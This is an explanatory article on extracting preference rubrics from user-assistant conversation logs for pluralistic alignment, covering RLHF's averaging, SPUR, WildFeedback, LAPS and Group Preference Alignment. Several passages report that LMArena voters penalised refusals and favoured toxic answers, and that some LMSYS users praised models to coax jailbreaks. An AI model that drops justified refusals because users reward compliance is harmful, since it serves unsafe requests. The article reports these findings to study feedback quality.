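# Extracting preference rubrics from user conversations for pluralistic alignment

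## What a preference rubric is

A preference rubric is a plain-language list of criteria for what a particular user or group of users wants from an AI assistant's answers. A beginner's rubric might include "gives step-by-step guidance", and an expert's might include "leaves out definitions of basic terms". Since about 2025, researchers have extracted rubrics from logs of real conversations between people and assistants, and used them to judge, prompt or train large language models (LLMs). This work is part of pluralistic alignment, the branch of AI alignment research that deals with people who want different things from the same system.

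### The trouble with pooled preferences

Developers usually teach a model what a good answer is by collecting comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their pooled choices, then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF moves a model towards the most common preferences among the annotators, even where users want different things from the same request.

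Annotators may not resemble the users, as when laypeople label answers that specialists will read. What people want also changes with the task. An expert who expects precise terminology in a lesson may want only a concise debugging strategy when a program fails. The underlying problem with RLHF, according to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), is that it fits a model to an "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise.

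The labels bear this out. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven widely used preference datasets and found that they conflict. On LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lost 14 points. Reddit users rewarded slang and jokes, and the annotators of two other datasets marked them down. A developer who mixes these sources, which is common practice, may be training on contradictory signals. (Some of the conflict surely comes from the setting and not from the people. The same person may enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike it in a careful answer about medication.)

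### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can account for disagreement, and most later work uses their terms. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a reference population would.

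*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the answer covers the defensible positions, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping current access. Under steerable pluralism, someone sets a condition, such as priority for people with limited mobility, and the model has to reason from it coherently. Under distributional pluralism, if residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three positions, the model's answers should split the same way.

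Rubric extraction mainly serves steerable pluralism. In the notation of Sorensen and colleagues, a model M is steerable if, given a query x and an attribute a, it produces an answer M(x, a) that faithfully reflects a. The attribute can be a culture, a school of thought or a value. A preference rubric is one way to specify the attribute in detail. For example, a label might only identify the user as a novice, while a rubric lists what novices have shown they want. A rubric does little for distributional pluralism because it doesn't record how common each preference is in a population. It is also meant to produce one fitting answer rather than a survey of views.

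Researchers disagree about whether a rubric for a single user counts as pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism because the model adopts one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field because predicting what one person likes does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider population. Their caution about what a good result proves seems right, even if both fields use the same techniques.

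Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering a model by broadly defined attributes can lead to stereotyping and oversimplify the people those attributes are meant to represent. A rubric drawn from what people wrote is more likely to avoid this than a label is, but a group rubric still applies one list of criteria to everyone in the group.

### Criteria and scores

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs, with each criterion separate from the others and open to an independent, repeatable check. Formally, for a prompt x,

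R(x) = {c1, ..., cK},

where each criterion c is a short text that an answer can meet or fail. Checking is usually the job of an LLM judge, a language model that a researcher prompts to assess answers. In the version that Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, use, the judge v returns 1 if answer y meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and the score is the share of criteria met:

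s(x, y) = [v(x, y, c1) + ... + v(x, y, cK)] / K.

Other authors give each criterion a weight, or let the judge award partial marks.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Its subject comes from Mondal and colleagues, who illustrate their method with experts and novices asking about the same tools. A novice asks how to use a .env file with Docker Compose. Docker Compose starts several pieces of software together from one configuration file, and a .env file is a plain text file that holds settings such as passwords. The short answer reads: "Put the variables in .env beside compose.yaml, reference them as ${NAME}, and check with docker compose config." The long answer explains what a .env file is for, numbers the steps from creating it to starting the containers, and prints both files in full, but includes no way to check the result.

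| Criterion in the novice rubric | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what a .env file is | 0 | 1 |
| Numbers the steps from creating the file to starting the containers | 0 | 1 |
| Prints both files in full | 0 | 1 |
| Names a command that checks the result | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The long answer scores higher, and the table also shows how to improve it. Now suppose an expert sends the same question. The expert's rubric might keep the last criterion and replace the others with "stays under fifty words", "leaves out definitions of basic terms" and "quotes only the lines that change". The short answer then scores 4/4 and the long one 0/4, even though the prompt and the answers are the same. A preference rubric therefore can't be written as R(x), a function of the prompt alone, because it also depends on who is asking and what they are trying to get done.

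The "who" is often a user group, meaning users whom the researcher treats as sharing preferences, such as novices or users in one country. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) defines a group broadly as any collection of agents, even a single persona. The "what" is the intent, which Mondal and colleagues define as the domain and the task together, such as programming (the domain) and debugging (the task).

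The share-of-criteria score can rank a wrong answer above a correct one, which affects every method built on it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "Canberra", with one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3, while a correct answer in the wrong style scores 1/3. Preference rubrics are especially prone to this error because so many of their criteria concern style and manner, even though a user who likes numbered steps does not value them more than a working command.

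### What sets a rubric apart

A scalar reward, the single number that a reward model gives an answer, would rank the two Docker answers without showing why. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names this opacity as a main reason for the move to rubrics. Readable features can miss some of the preferences that a reward model picks up, though. Movva and colleagues predicted annotators' choices from a handful of such features, and on average got 67 per cent of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved.

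A persona is a written description of a real or invented person or group that a model receives as context, such as "You are helping a novice programmer." It takes almost no effort to write, but the model must infer from its training data what such a novice would like. Mondal and colleagues argue that these inferences are unlikely to cover the range of things that group members ask for in different situations. A rubric's criteria may also be wrong, but a person can find and remove the wrong ones.

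A preference rubric differs from a free-text user summary in form. A summary such as "New to Docker, runs a small web shop, appreciates patience" mixes facts about the person with wishes about the answer, and a judge cannot mark an answer against it item by item. The distinction is not sharp, since rewriting the wishes as separate, checkable statements produces a rubric.

A constitution, as Constitutional AI popularized the term in 2022, is a fixed set of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that applies to every input. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of conditioning. A constitution is a prior over criteria, P(R), and a rubric for one prompt comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x). A preference rubric for a group and an intent would be narrower than a constitution and broader than a rubric for one prompt.

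Another difference, which the notation doesn't show, is that a constitution sets out what the developer has decided the model should do, while a preference rubric records what some users seem to want. The LMArena votes show why a developer needs both. Voters there disliked refusals and often chose toxic answers over them, so a rubric faithful to those votes would include a criterion against refusing. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, the model's safety score rose by 37 per cent with no loss in general performance. Sorensen and colleagues likewise want customization to stay within guardrails.

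### Where the criteria come from

The easiest way to get a rubric is from the prompt alone. A researcher asks a language model what an ideal answer would contain and uses the reply as the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* uses a more elaborate version of this method, starting from an empty list and adding criteria one at a time. Each candidate criterion has to pass two tests. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then makes the smallest edit that causes it to fail. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits that answer to comply. The criterion stays only if an LLM comparator prefers the complying version both times.

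The second test is needed because the first is too easy to pass. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question asking which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, with the candidate criterion "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". Removing the steps from a two-step answer leaves only "(C)", which loses to the original, so the criterion passes the first test. But an answer written from scratch can justify 29 in a single step, and adding a second step does not improve it, so the criterion is rejected. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers averaged 79.2 per cent across nine evaluation sets with rubrics built this way, compared with 71.1 per cent with rubrics that the same model wrote in one pass.

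The prime-number example is awkward for preference rubrics because a student who is learning to factorize might want exactly those two steps. The comparator judges which answer is better without considering any particular reader, and a method that uses only the prompt has no information about who sent it.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives rubrics from labelled pairs of answers. It shows a model a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and asks for criteria that explain the difference. The model produces hard rules, which are explicit demands in the prompt, and principles, which are unstated qualities such as sound reasoning. The model then judges the pair again using the rubric, and *OpenRubrics* discards the rubric if the verdict contradicts the original label. It uses the remaining rubrics to train one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them. Together,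 these two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 across a set of reward-modelling benchmarks, against 61.7 for the best alternative of similar size.

This is still a rubric for everyone, because the trained rubric writer receives only the prompt. The novice and the expert with their .env files would get the same list. Some of the labels also don't come from people, since Liu and colleagues used existing reward models to rank the answers in the science and medical portions of the data.

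Movva and colleagues also start from labelled pairs but look for patterns across a whole dataset. They turn each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning, take the difference between the two answers in a pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network represents each difference using a few active features from a fixed set, about four of 32 in their case. A language model then names each feature, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much the feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. The features also make sense to people. Where annotators had explained their choices in writing, 60.4 per cent of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

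Unlike *OpenRubrics*, this method can capture differences between people. Movva and colleagues used a few labelled examples from each annotator to fit individual weights to the features, which improved predictions of that annotator's other choices. They could also limit the tuning to harmless preferences, so that a user gets paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting only opinions they agree with.

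Annotators comparing two answers can only express preferences about the ways the answers differ, so the people who build a dataset in effect decide which preferences it can reveal. If both answers to every question are equally secular, the dataset can't show who would have preferred a religious one. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. In one, the answers came from 21 different models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. The other used a single model, prompted to give answers with diverse values, and those answers varied in substance.

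In conversation logs, unlike in both other sources, users chose their own tasks, such as fixing a program or finishing a story. The same users, rather than hired raters, reacted to the answers. Some thank the assistant or press a thumbs-up button, while others complain or rephrase the request. Researchers turn these reactions into satisfaction judgments, which label whether the user's next message shows satisfaction with the answer. Logs also let researchers compare groups on the same kind of request, by country where the metadata include a location, or by expertise where a classifier can estimate it from the text. Logs are also plentiful. WildChat, a public collection, holds about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and companies such as Microsoft have their own logs.

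A log of an ordinary conversation contains no rejected answer, because the user sees only one reply per turn. The researcher has to infer from the next message whether the user liked the reply, and then which of its many features were the reason.

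## Reading satisfaction and preference from a conversation

Suppose the novice with the Docker question reads the short answer and writes back, "Thanks, but where do I put this file?" The message mixes thanks with complaint and only hints at what the novice would have preferred, such as numbered steps or the name of the folder. Researchers have tried to estimate satisfaction from dialogue since at least the 1990s. Work on rubric extraction usually starts from a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, which labels conversations SAT (satisfaction) or DSAT (dissatisfaction).

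### SPUR

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR). It requires a small set of conversations that are already labeled, for example with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

GPT-4 reads each of these conversations with its verdict and explains the verdict by listing up to three ways the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The explanations overlap heavily, and there are too many to fit in one prompt, so GPT-4 condenses them in batches. It writes a ten-item rubric from the first batch, then writes a new ten-item rubric by combining each later batch with the previous rubric. It does this once for satisfaction and once for dissatisfaction.

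To score a new conversation, GPT-4 goes through all twenty items. An item gets 0 if the conversation doesn't show the behaviour it describes. If it does, the item gets 1 to 10, depending on how much the behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. The final score is

R = (s1 + ... + s10) − (d1 + ... + d10),

where each s is the score of a SAT item and each d the score of a DSAT item. If a user thanks the assistant (say 4) but also points out a mistake (say 8), R is −4, which suggests dissatisfaction.

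SPUR's items describe what users do, such as expressing gratitude or giving negative feedback, so they are not yet criteria for answers.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 anonymized conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, and on three smaller sets of task-oriented dialogues. The table gives F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels that the method finds). The embedding-based methods in the last column turn the text into numerical vectors and train a conventional predictor on them.

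| Dataset | Conversations | Share used for training | SPUR | GPT-4 without a learned rubric or examples | Best embedding-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 50,000 | 0.8% | 75.4 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| MWOZ | 1,155 | 5% | 59.0 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| SGD | 1,638 | 5% | 72.6 | 71.9 | 66.3 |
| ReDial | 1,387 | 5% | 66.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

SPUR came first on all four datasets, but by only two points on Copilot and less than one on SGD. It labelled 77.2 per cent of the Copilot conversations correctly, as measured by weighted recall. A reward model trained for RLHF did much worse on MWOZ, at 40.7. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because such a model learns from outside annotators and not from the person in the conversation.

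The signs of satisfaction also depend on the system. In MWOZ, a set of dialogues with a booking chatbot, users show satisfaction by confirming a booking and dissatisfaction by settling for a choice they like less. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot rubric with one learned from MWOZ, F1 rose by 20.8 per cent. A rubric learned from one product may therefore miss many of the ways users of another show satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

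SPUR judges a whole conversation, whereas rubric extraction requires knowing which answer caused the reaction. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that SPUR judged single utterances relatively poorly, and suggested that a method built for whole sessions may not transfer. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) still includes a SPUR-style baseline that gives a model the learned SAT and DSAT criteria and asks which ones a conversation matches.

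### WildFeedback

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which involved several of the same Microsoft researchers, turned these labels into training data. It adapted the SPUR rubrics into nine SAT criteria, including gratitude, praise and learning, and nine DSAT criteria, including requests for revision, factual errors, insufficient detail and style. GPT-4 then applied the criteria to each user utterance in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat.

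It found 8,186 SAT utterances and 27,711 DSAT utterances. About 12.8 per cent of the conversations contained a signal. To check the labels, Shi and colleagues compared them with expert annotators' labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.69 for SAT and 0.50 for DSAT, about the same as the human annotators did with each other. The DSAT labels, which matter most for finding out what went wrong, are therefore less reliable than the SAT labels.

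Shi and colleagues used each answer that drew a DSAT reaction as the rejected half of a preference pair. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, for example "the user prefers concise and direct answers", then answered the original request again with this summary as an instruction. The new answer became the preferred half. In a second version of the data, a smaller model wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. The resulting dataset has 20,281 samples.

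However, no user saw or chose the preferred answers. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs with GPT-4 as the judge. Without the summary, the judge often favoured answers that a model had written without knowing the user's preferences. With the summary as a checklist, it chose the preferred answers GPT-4 had written more than 70 per cent of the time. This second result is partly circular because GPT-4 wrote those answers to fit the summary. If it misread the user, the answer and the checklist contain the same mistake.

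Training on the data improved results on general benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4. Qwen 2, another small model, did slightly better with UltraFeedback, at 40.6 per cent against 39.4 per cent.

WildFeedback's stated goal was "the broader mode of all individuals' preferences", and its test set kept the samples whose preferences were most typical of their cluster, so it was not a pluralistic method. Mondal and colleagues later used satisfaction labels to compare groups, but the labels rely on the same assumptions whatever they are used for.

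### How common and how reliable the signals are

Later work found user feedback more often. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations turn by turn and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second user turns and in 85 of the 86 turns from the fifth onwards. WildFeedback, which also used WildChat, had found a signal in only one in eight multi-turn conversations.

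The definitions probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues counted any rephrased request, and any request for information missing from the previous answer, as negative feedback. By that standard, most of a long conversation is feedback. Automatic detection may explain some of the rest. Human annotators agreed well on whether a turn contained feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, with an improved prompt, found only 36 per cent of the feedback turns, and 39 per cent of the turns it flagged contained no feedback. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current model may do better.

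The signals that researchers do find lean towards complaints. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users comment more readily when they are dissatisfied, so their dataset under-represents satisfied users. In a week of Copilot production data, Lin and colleagues found that users gave more of their positive feedback with the thumb buttons and more of their negative feedback in words. A text-only public log would therefore miss much of the positive feedback.

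Praise can also be a misleading sign of a good response. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read them, they found that users tended to praise the assistant for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, a log from a site where people go to test models, some users praised the model to encourage it as they tried to "jailbreak" it (talk it out of its safety rules).

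Researchers disagree about whether the signals are useful for training. Liu and colleagues used the content of users' complaints to regenerate answers, then trained a model on the new answers. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex requests, and they concluded that user feedback is a noisy learning signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They asked two models to revise 1,000 answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model resolved the issue in 89 per cent of cases when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it did not. The smaller model resolved it in 53 and 26 per cent of cases, respectively. Yet an LLM judge comparing the two revisions preferred the ones made without the complaint.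 Even when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it only 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

Those last figures are unreliable, because the automatic test for whether a revision fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (kappa 0.24). In a more controlled experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, so they knew the correct fix. There the test agreed well with humans (0.81), but the judge still chose the larger model's correct revision over an incorrect alternative only 54.6 per cent of the time.

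Liu and colleagues' own data suggest the same thing. Their reward model compared answers that a model wrote with the user's complaint in view to answers that the same model wrote from scratch. The reward model scored the informed answer higher 19 per cent of the time when given only the original request, and 48 per cent when also given the complaint. So the feedback does seem to contain information, which a judge tends to miss if it isn't given the complaint. Even with the complaint, though, the reward model didn't clearly favour the informed answers.

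### Four premises

To get from a user's message to a criterion, a method has to assume four things:

1. The message expresses a judgment.
2. The judgment is about the answer.
3. The judgment reflects a lasting preference.
4. The model names that preference correctly.

If each of these four held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the full inference would be right about 41 per cent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured all four on the same log. Pooling thousands of conversations reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that all lean the same way, which several ordinary kinds of message produce.

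**Polite thanks** may express no judgment, since many people write "thanks" to end a conversation even when it didn't help them. The word is still informative on average. All twenty items of the Copilot rubric, including gratitude, scored differently in conversations with a thumbs-up than in those with a thumbs-down. But it is very weak evidence of what the user liked. The novice who writes "thanks" after a long answer might have valued the numbered steps, or might have copied the last line and ignored the rest.

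**A follow-up question** can count as satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, depending on the labeller. Lin and colleagues treat continued questions as a possible sign that accurate information has made the user curious. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but they also discuss an alternative scheme with a category for follow-ups that are not feedback. Each reading is sometimes right. The novice's question about where to put the file suggests that the answer left out a step, but a question about running the same setup on a server might mean that everything had worked. Labelling every follow-up as a complaint will therefore make curious users look dissatisfied.

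**Silence** leaves a method with no feedback to label. A user who leaves after one answer may have fixed their program or given up. WildFeedback detected no feedback signal in 87 per cent of multi-turn conversations, and a conversation that ends after one answer has no later user message that could contain one. A rubric drawn from the remaining conversations describes the preferences of users who comment on answers. If experts tend to copy a command and leave while novices stay to ask questions, the log will contain more evidence about novices.

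**Anger at a justified refusal** may satisfy all four premises and still reveal a preference that a developer shouldn't act on, as the LMArena votes against refusals do. Shi and colleagues told the model that wrote the preferred answers to keep them safe and ran some conversations through a moderation filter, but they call these measures "not foolproof". The problem may be smaller in complaints than in praise. In samples from WildChat and LMSYS, Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

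Some dissatisfaction comes from the user's expectations or a poorly written request rather than from the answer. WildFeedback includes "unrealistic expectation" among its criteria for dissatisfaction (DSAT). In LMSYS, though not in WildChat, the requests that led to negative feedback were of slightly lower quality than random ones.

**A complaint about a factual error** is a judgment about the answer, but it doesn't distinguish this user's preferences from anyone else's, since experts and novices both want a command that works. When expert annotators explained their dissatisfaction (DSAT) labels for WildFeedback, they cited factual errors and requests for revision most often, and style less often. A method that turns every complaint into a preference will fill its rubrics with criteria that apply to everyone.

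Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to separate complaints that apply to everyone from those specific to one user. They used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and 47.9 per cent was classified as applying. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1 per cent as correct. The other half of the feedback includes cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded this half because they wanted feedback for general training. It is the half worth keeping for a preference rubric, though a single message can't show whether the user is vegan or is cooking for a vegan guest.

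The hardest premise to check is that the model has named the user's preference correctly, because the log contains no correct answer to compare with. "Too long" could mean that the user wants fewer words, fewer definitions, or only the lines of the file that changed. Each would be a different criterion, and the model has to pick one. Some users say only that the answer was wrong.

### Asking the person

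The direct way to check a preference is to ask the person who expressed it. Joko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Doing Personal LAPS* while building a dataset of conversations about recipes and films. Each crowd worker played the user, giving their own real tastes, and also wrote the assistant's replies, using short suggestions from a language model about what to ask next. After each session, GPT-4 extracted the preferences under headings such as diet or cuisine, and the worker confirmed that each was correct and none was missing.

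The method produced 1,406 dialogues and 11,215 preferences. Human checkers found errors in 4.5 per cent of the preferences GPT-4 had extracted. That is a good result, but log-based methods are unlikely to match it. In a LAPS conversation, the assistant keeps asking what the user likes until the user says something like "I am a vegetarian". WildChat users are mostly trying to get something done, and they reveal their preferences indirectly, in a complaint or a second attempt at the same request. The preferences in LAPS are also about dishes and films, which are easier to put into words than what someone likes in an explanation.

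Joko and colleagues gave a model either the raw text of a user's earlier sessions or a short list of preferences that a trained extractor had drawn from them. With the list, the model's recipe recommendations took into account 41 per cent of the relevant preferences, compared with 31 per cent with the raw text, and the prompt was about a third as long. The recommendations also used more irrelevant preferences, and precision fell from 55 to 47 per cent.

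Confirmation is expensive, however, and researchers can't contact the anonymous users of an old log. A worker earned £14 for three sessions, which took about 65 minutes. A company with a live assistant could show users the criteria it has inferred and let them correct the list. This would test whether the model had identified the preference correctly and whether the preference lasted, but only for users who answered.

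### Users who are harder to please

A satisfaction model that is accurate on average may still predict particular users' satisfaction poorly. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) studied this in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which help-seekers regularly rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars. They classed users as the majority if more than 60 per cent of their ratings were four or five stars, and the rest as the minority, who accounted for 18.6 per cent of conversations. "Minority" here refers only to users who gave lower ratings, not to a demographic group.

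An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on all users' ratings, reached a weighted F1 of 0.84 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority on the validation set. Fu and colleagues then trained two models, assigned each user to the one that better predicted that user's dialogues, retrained each model on its assigned users, and repeated the process. Weighted F1 rose to 0.89 for the majority and 0.61 for the minority. In the variant that did best for the minority, the model also learned to reason about the user's intent, and the minority score rose from 0.37 to 0.70.

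The improvement comes partly from predicting each group's usual rating. In that best variant, the F1 for spotting low satisfaction among majority users fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and in another it fell to zero. A model that always predicts high satisfaction for generous raters will score well on them overall but miss the cases where one of them is disappointed. When Fu and colleagues used the two models to guide the training of a single model, the gains over all users were modest. The average F1 across high and low satisfaction rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for the basic version and from 0.58 to 0.59 for the reasoning version, where ordinary reinforcement learning had reached 0.61.

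The same study casts doubt on how well models explain a rating they already know, as GPT-4 does at the start of SPUR. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the user's score and asked it to explain the score step by step. It identified the supporter's strategy, out of seven possibilities, in only 61 to 63 per cent of cases, and its reasoning didn't fit the score in about a quarter of cases. An explanation of a known rating can sound convincing even if the model has misread the conversation.

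The kind of support also affected minority users' ratings more than majority users'. Minority users gave high ratings to 44 per cent of messages that dealt with feelings, for example by offering reassurance, and to 33 per cent of messages that asked questions, gave information or made suggestions. Among majority users, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent. A model fitted to all users at once estimated satisfaction less accurately for minority users than for majority users.

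## Rubrics from differences between groups

A rubric drawn from all users' satisfaction judgments together would describe the average user, which is what pluralistic alignment tries to avoid. Group Preference Alignment (GPA), by Mondal and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, first splits users into two groups and then records only the differences in what they want. The groups might be experts and novices, or users in the United States and users in China. In an earlier version of the paper, Mondal and colleagues suggest that a developer interested in a single group can compare it with the whole user population.

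### The extraction algorithm

GPA starts from a log in which every conversation has a group label and an intent label. GPT-4o has also rated some turns +1 for satisfaction (SAT) or −1 for dissatisfaction (DSAT), based on the user's next message. The extraction takes seven steps. GPT-4o infers the preferences in step 1 and compares and rates them in steps 4 and 5. The sorting, splitting and filtering don't use a model.

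1. For each judged turn, the model reads the conversation and the user's reaction. It writes down what the user expected and why the answer pleased or frustrated them.
2. GPA sorts these explanations by group and intent. Explanations of satisfaction and of dissatisfaction go into the same set.
3. It splits each set into minibatches of m explanations.
4. The model compares one minibatch from each group and names the aspects on which the preferences differ, such as "step-by-step guidance". It also receives the aspects from earlier comparisons and revises that list.
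5. It rates each aspect from 1 (no observed difference) to 5 (a stark difference), and explains the rating in two or three sentences.
6. GPA repeats steps 4 and 5 for every pair of minibatches.
7. It keeps the aspects whose final rating r is above a threshold ℓ.

The rubric for an intent I is therefore

R(I) = {a : r(a) > ℓ},

where a runs over the aspects that the model has named for that intent.

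For the two users with the .env file, the model might explain the novice's reaction as "expected to learn which folder the file goes in" and the expert's as "expected only the line that changes". Many such explanations could lead to the aspect "step-by-step guidance", with a rating of 4 and a note that novices want the steps in order while experts would rather skip them. A judge can't tell from the aspect's name alone whether steps are good or bad for a given user, so the aspect isn't yet a criterion. The note adds each group's preference, which turns the aspect into two criteria, "numbers the steps" for novices and "gives only the lines that change" for experts.

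Mondal and colleagues call the rating a significance score, but it does not measure statistical significance. The model rates two batches of text as a whole, without counting how many explanations in each group mention an aspect, so nobody can calculate how likely the difference is to have arisen by chance. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference datasets are easier to test, since each one is a number that can go into a regression.

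The order of the comparisons may also matter. In Mondal and colleagues' pseudocode, the list and ratings from each comparison replace the previous ones, with no averaging. The prompt instructs the model to take earlier observations into account, but an aspect rated 2 in fifty comparisons and 4 in the last one could still end up in the rubric. Rerunning the extraction with the minibatches in a different order would show how often this happens.

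### When the rubric is empty

A GPA rubric contains only differences in how experts and novices react to the same kinds of answer. If no aspect passes the threshold for an intent, the rubric for that intent is empty and the assistant answers both groups in the same way. Mondal and colleagues use the example of fixing a syntax error, where both groups want the same fix. This is an advantage over a persona prompt, because telling a model that the user is a novice is likely to change the answer whether or not novices want anything different.

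An empty rubric can also mean that the log holds too little evidence. Under the comparison prompt, the model must give an aspect the lowest rating, 1, if either group has no data on it. This keeps the model from guessing, but it gives missing data the same rating as agreement between the groups. It can also hide a real difference. Suppose novices keep asking for numbered steps and experts never mention steps. The experts' silence may be the clearest sign that the groups differ, yet the aspect gets a 1.

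GPA also leaves out anything both groups want, so "the command works" will never appear in its rubrics. A judge that scored answers by the share of criteria met, as in the Canberra example, could therefore give full marks to a wrong answer, so GPA's criteria need to supplement some general standard of quality. An empty rubric also doesn't mean the users are happy, because both groups may be complaining about the same fault.

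There is little evidence on how large a difference must be before tailoring an answer is worthwhile. Mondal and colleagues took ten programming prompts from WildChat and scored how much the expert and novice versions of each answer differed on the rubric. They tried four thresholds for deciding which prompts should get a tailored answer. The first author, acting as an expert programmer, compared the tailored and untailored answers to each prompt. A decision counted as correct if it gave her the version she preferred.

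| Threshold | Prompts that got a tailored answer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 3 or 4 is best, but their numbers don't fit the rule they describe. They say that a prompt gets a tailored answer if its score exceeds the threshold. Scores go no higher than 5, so the top row, where the threshold is 5, should show no tailored answers, and lower thresholds should produce more. Instead, the table shows fewer tailored answers as the threshold falls.

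The rows are also inconsistent about how often the judge preferred the tailored version. At a threshold of 4, seven answers were tailored and all ten decisions were correct, so she must have preferred the tailored version for exactly seven prompts. At a threshold of 3, six answers were tailored and all ten decisions were again correct, which implies exactly six. Even without these problems, a test with ten prompts and one judge, who was also an author, would be weak evidence. It does suggest that tailoring every answer is a mistake, since on any reading of the table she preferred the untailored version for three or four of the ten prompts.

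### Who counts as an expert

Mondal and colleagues used Microsoft's Copilot conversations and the public WildChat collection. They kept a tenth of each for testing and extracted rubrics from the rest.

| Log | Subject | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Programming and software | 2,200 expert and 5,800 novice conversations |
| WildChat | Programming and software | 6,000 expert and 2,000 novice conversations |
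| WildChat | Creative writing and editing | 8,000 conversations from the USA and 800 from China |

Each user's country comes from WildChat's location metadata. Neither log records expertise, so GPT-4o estimated it from the conversation. The prompt defines four labels: novice, intermediate, expert and unknown. Under these definitions, a novice asks vague or basic questions and has trouble with the terminology, while an expert uses specialized terms correctly and asks about deeper implications. The experiments compare only experts with novices.

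To check GPT-4o's labels, the first author labelled 100 random conversations herself. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which would mean matching labels on 94 per cent of conversations if the two labels were equally common. Errors at that rate would do little harm. If 6 per cent of the conversations in each group belonged in the other, every observed difference between the groups would be the true difference multiplied by 1 − 0.06 − 0.06, or 12 per cent smaller.

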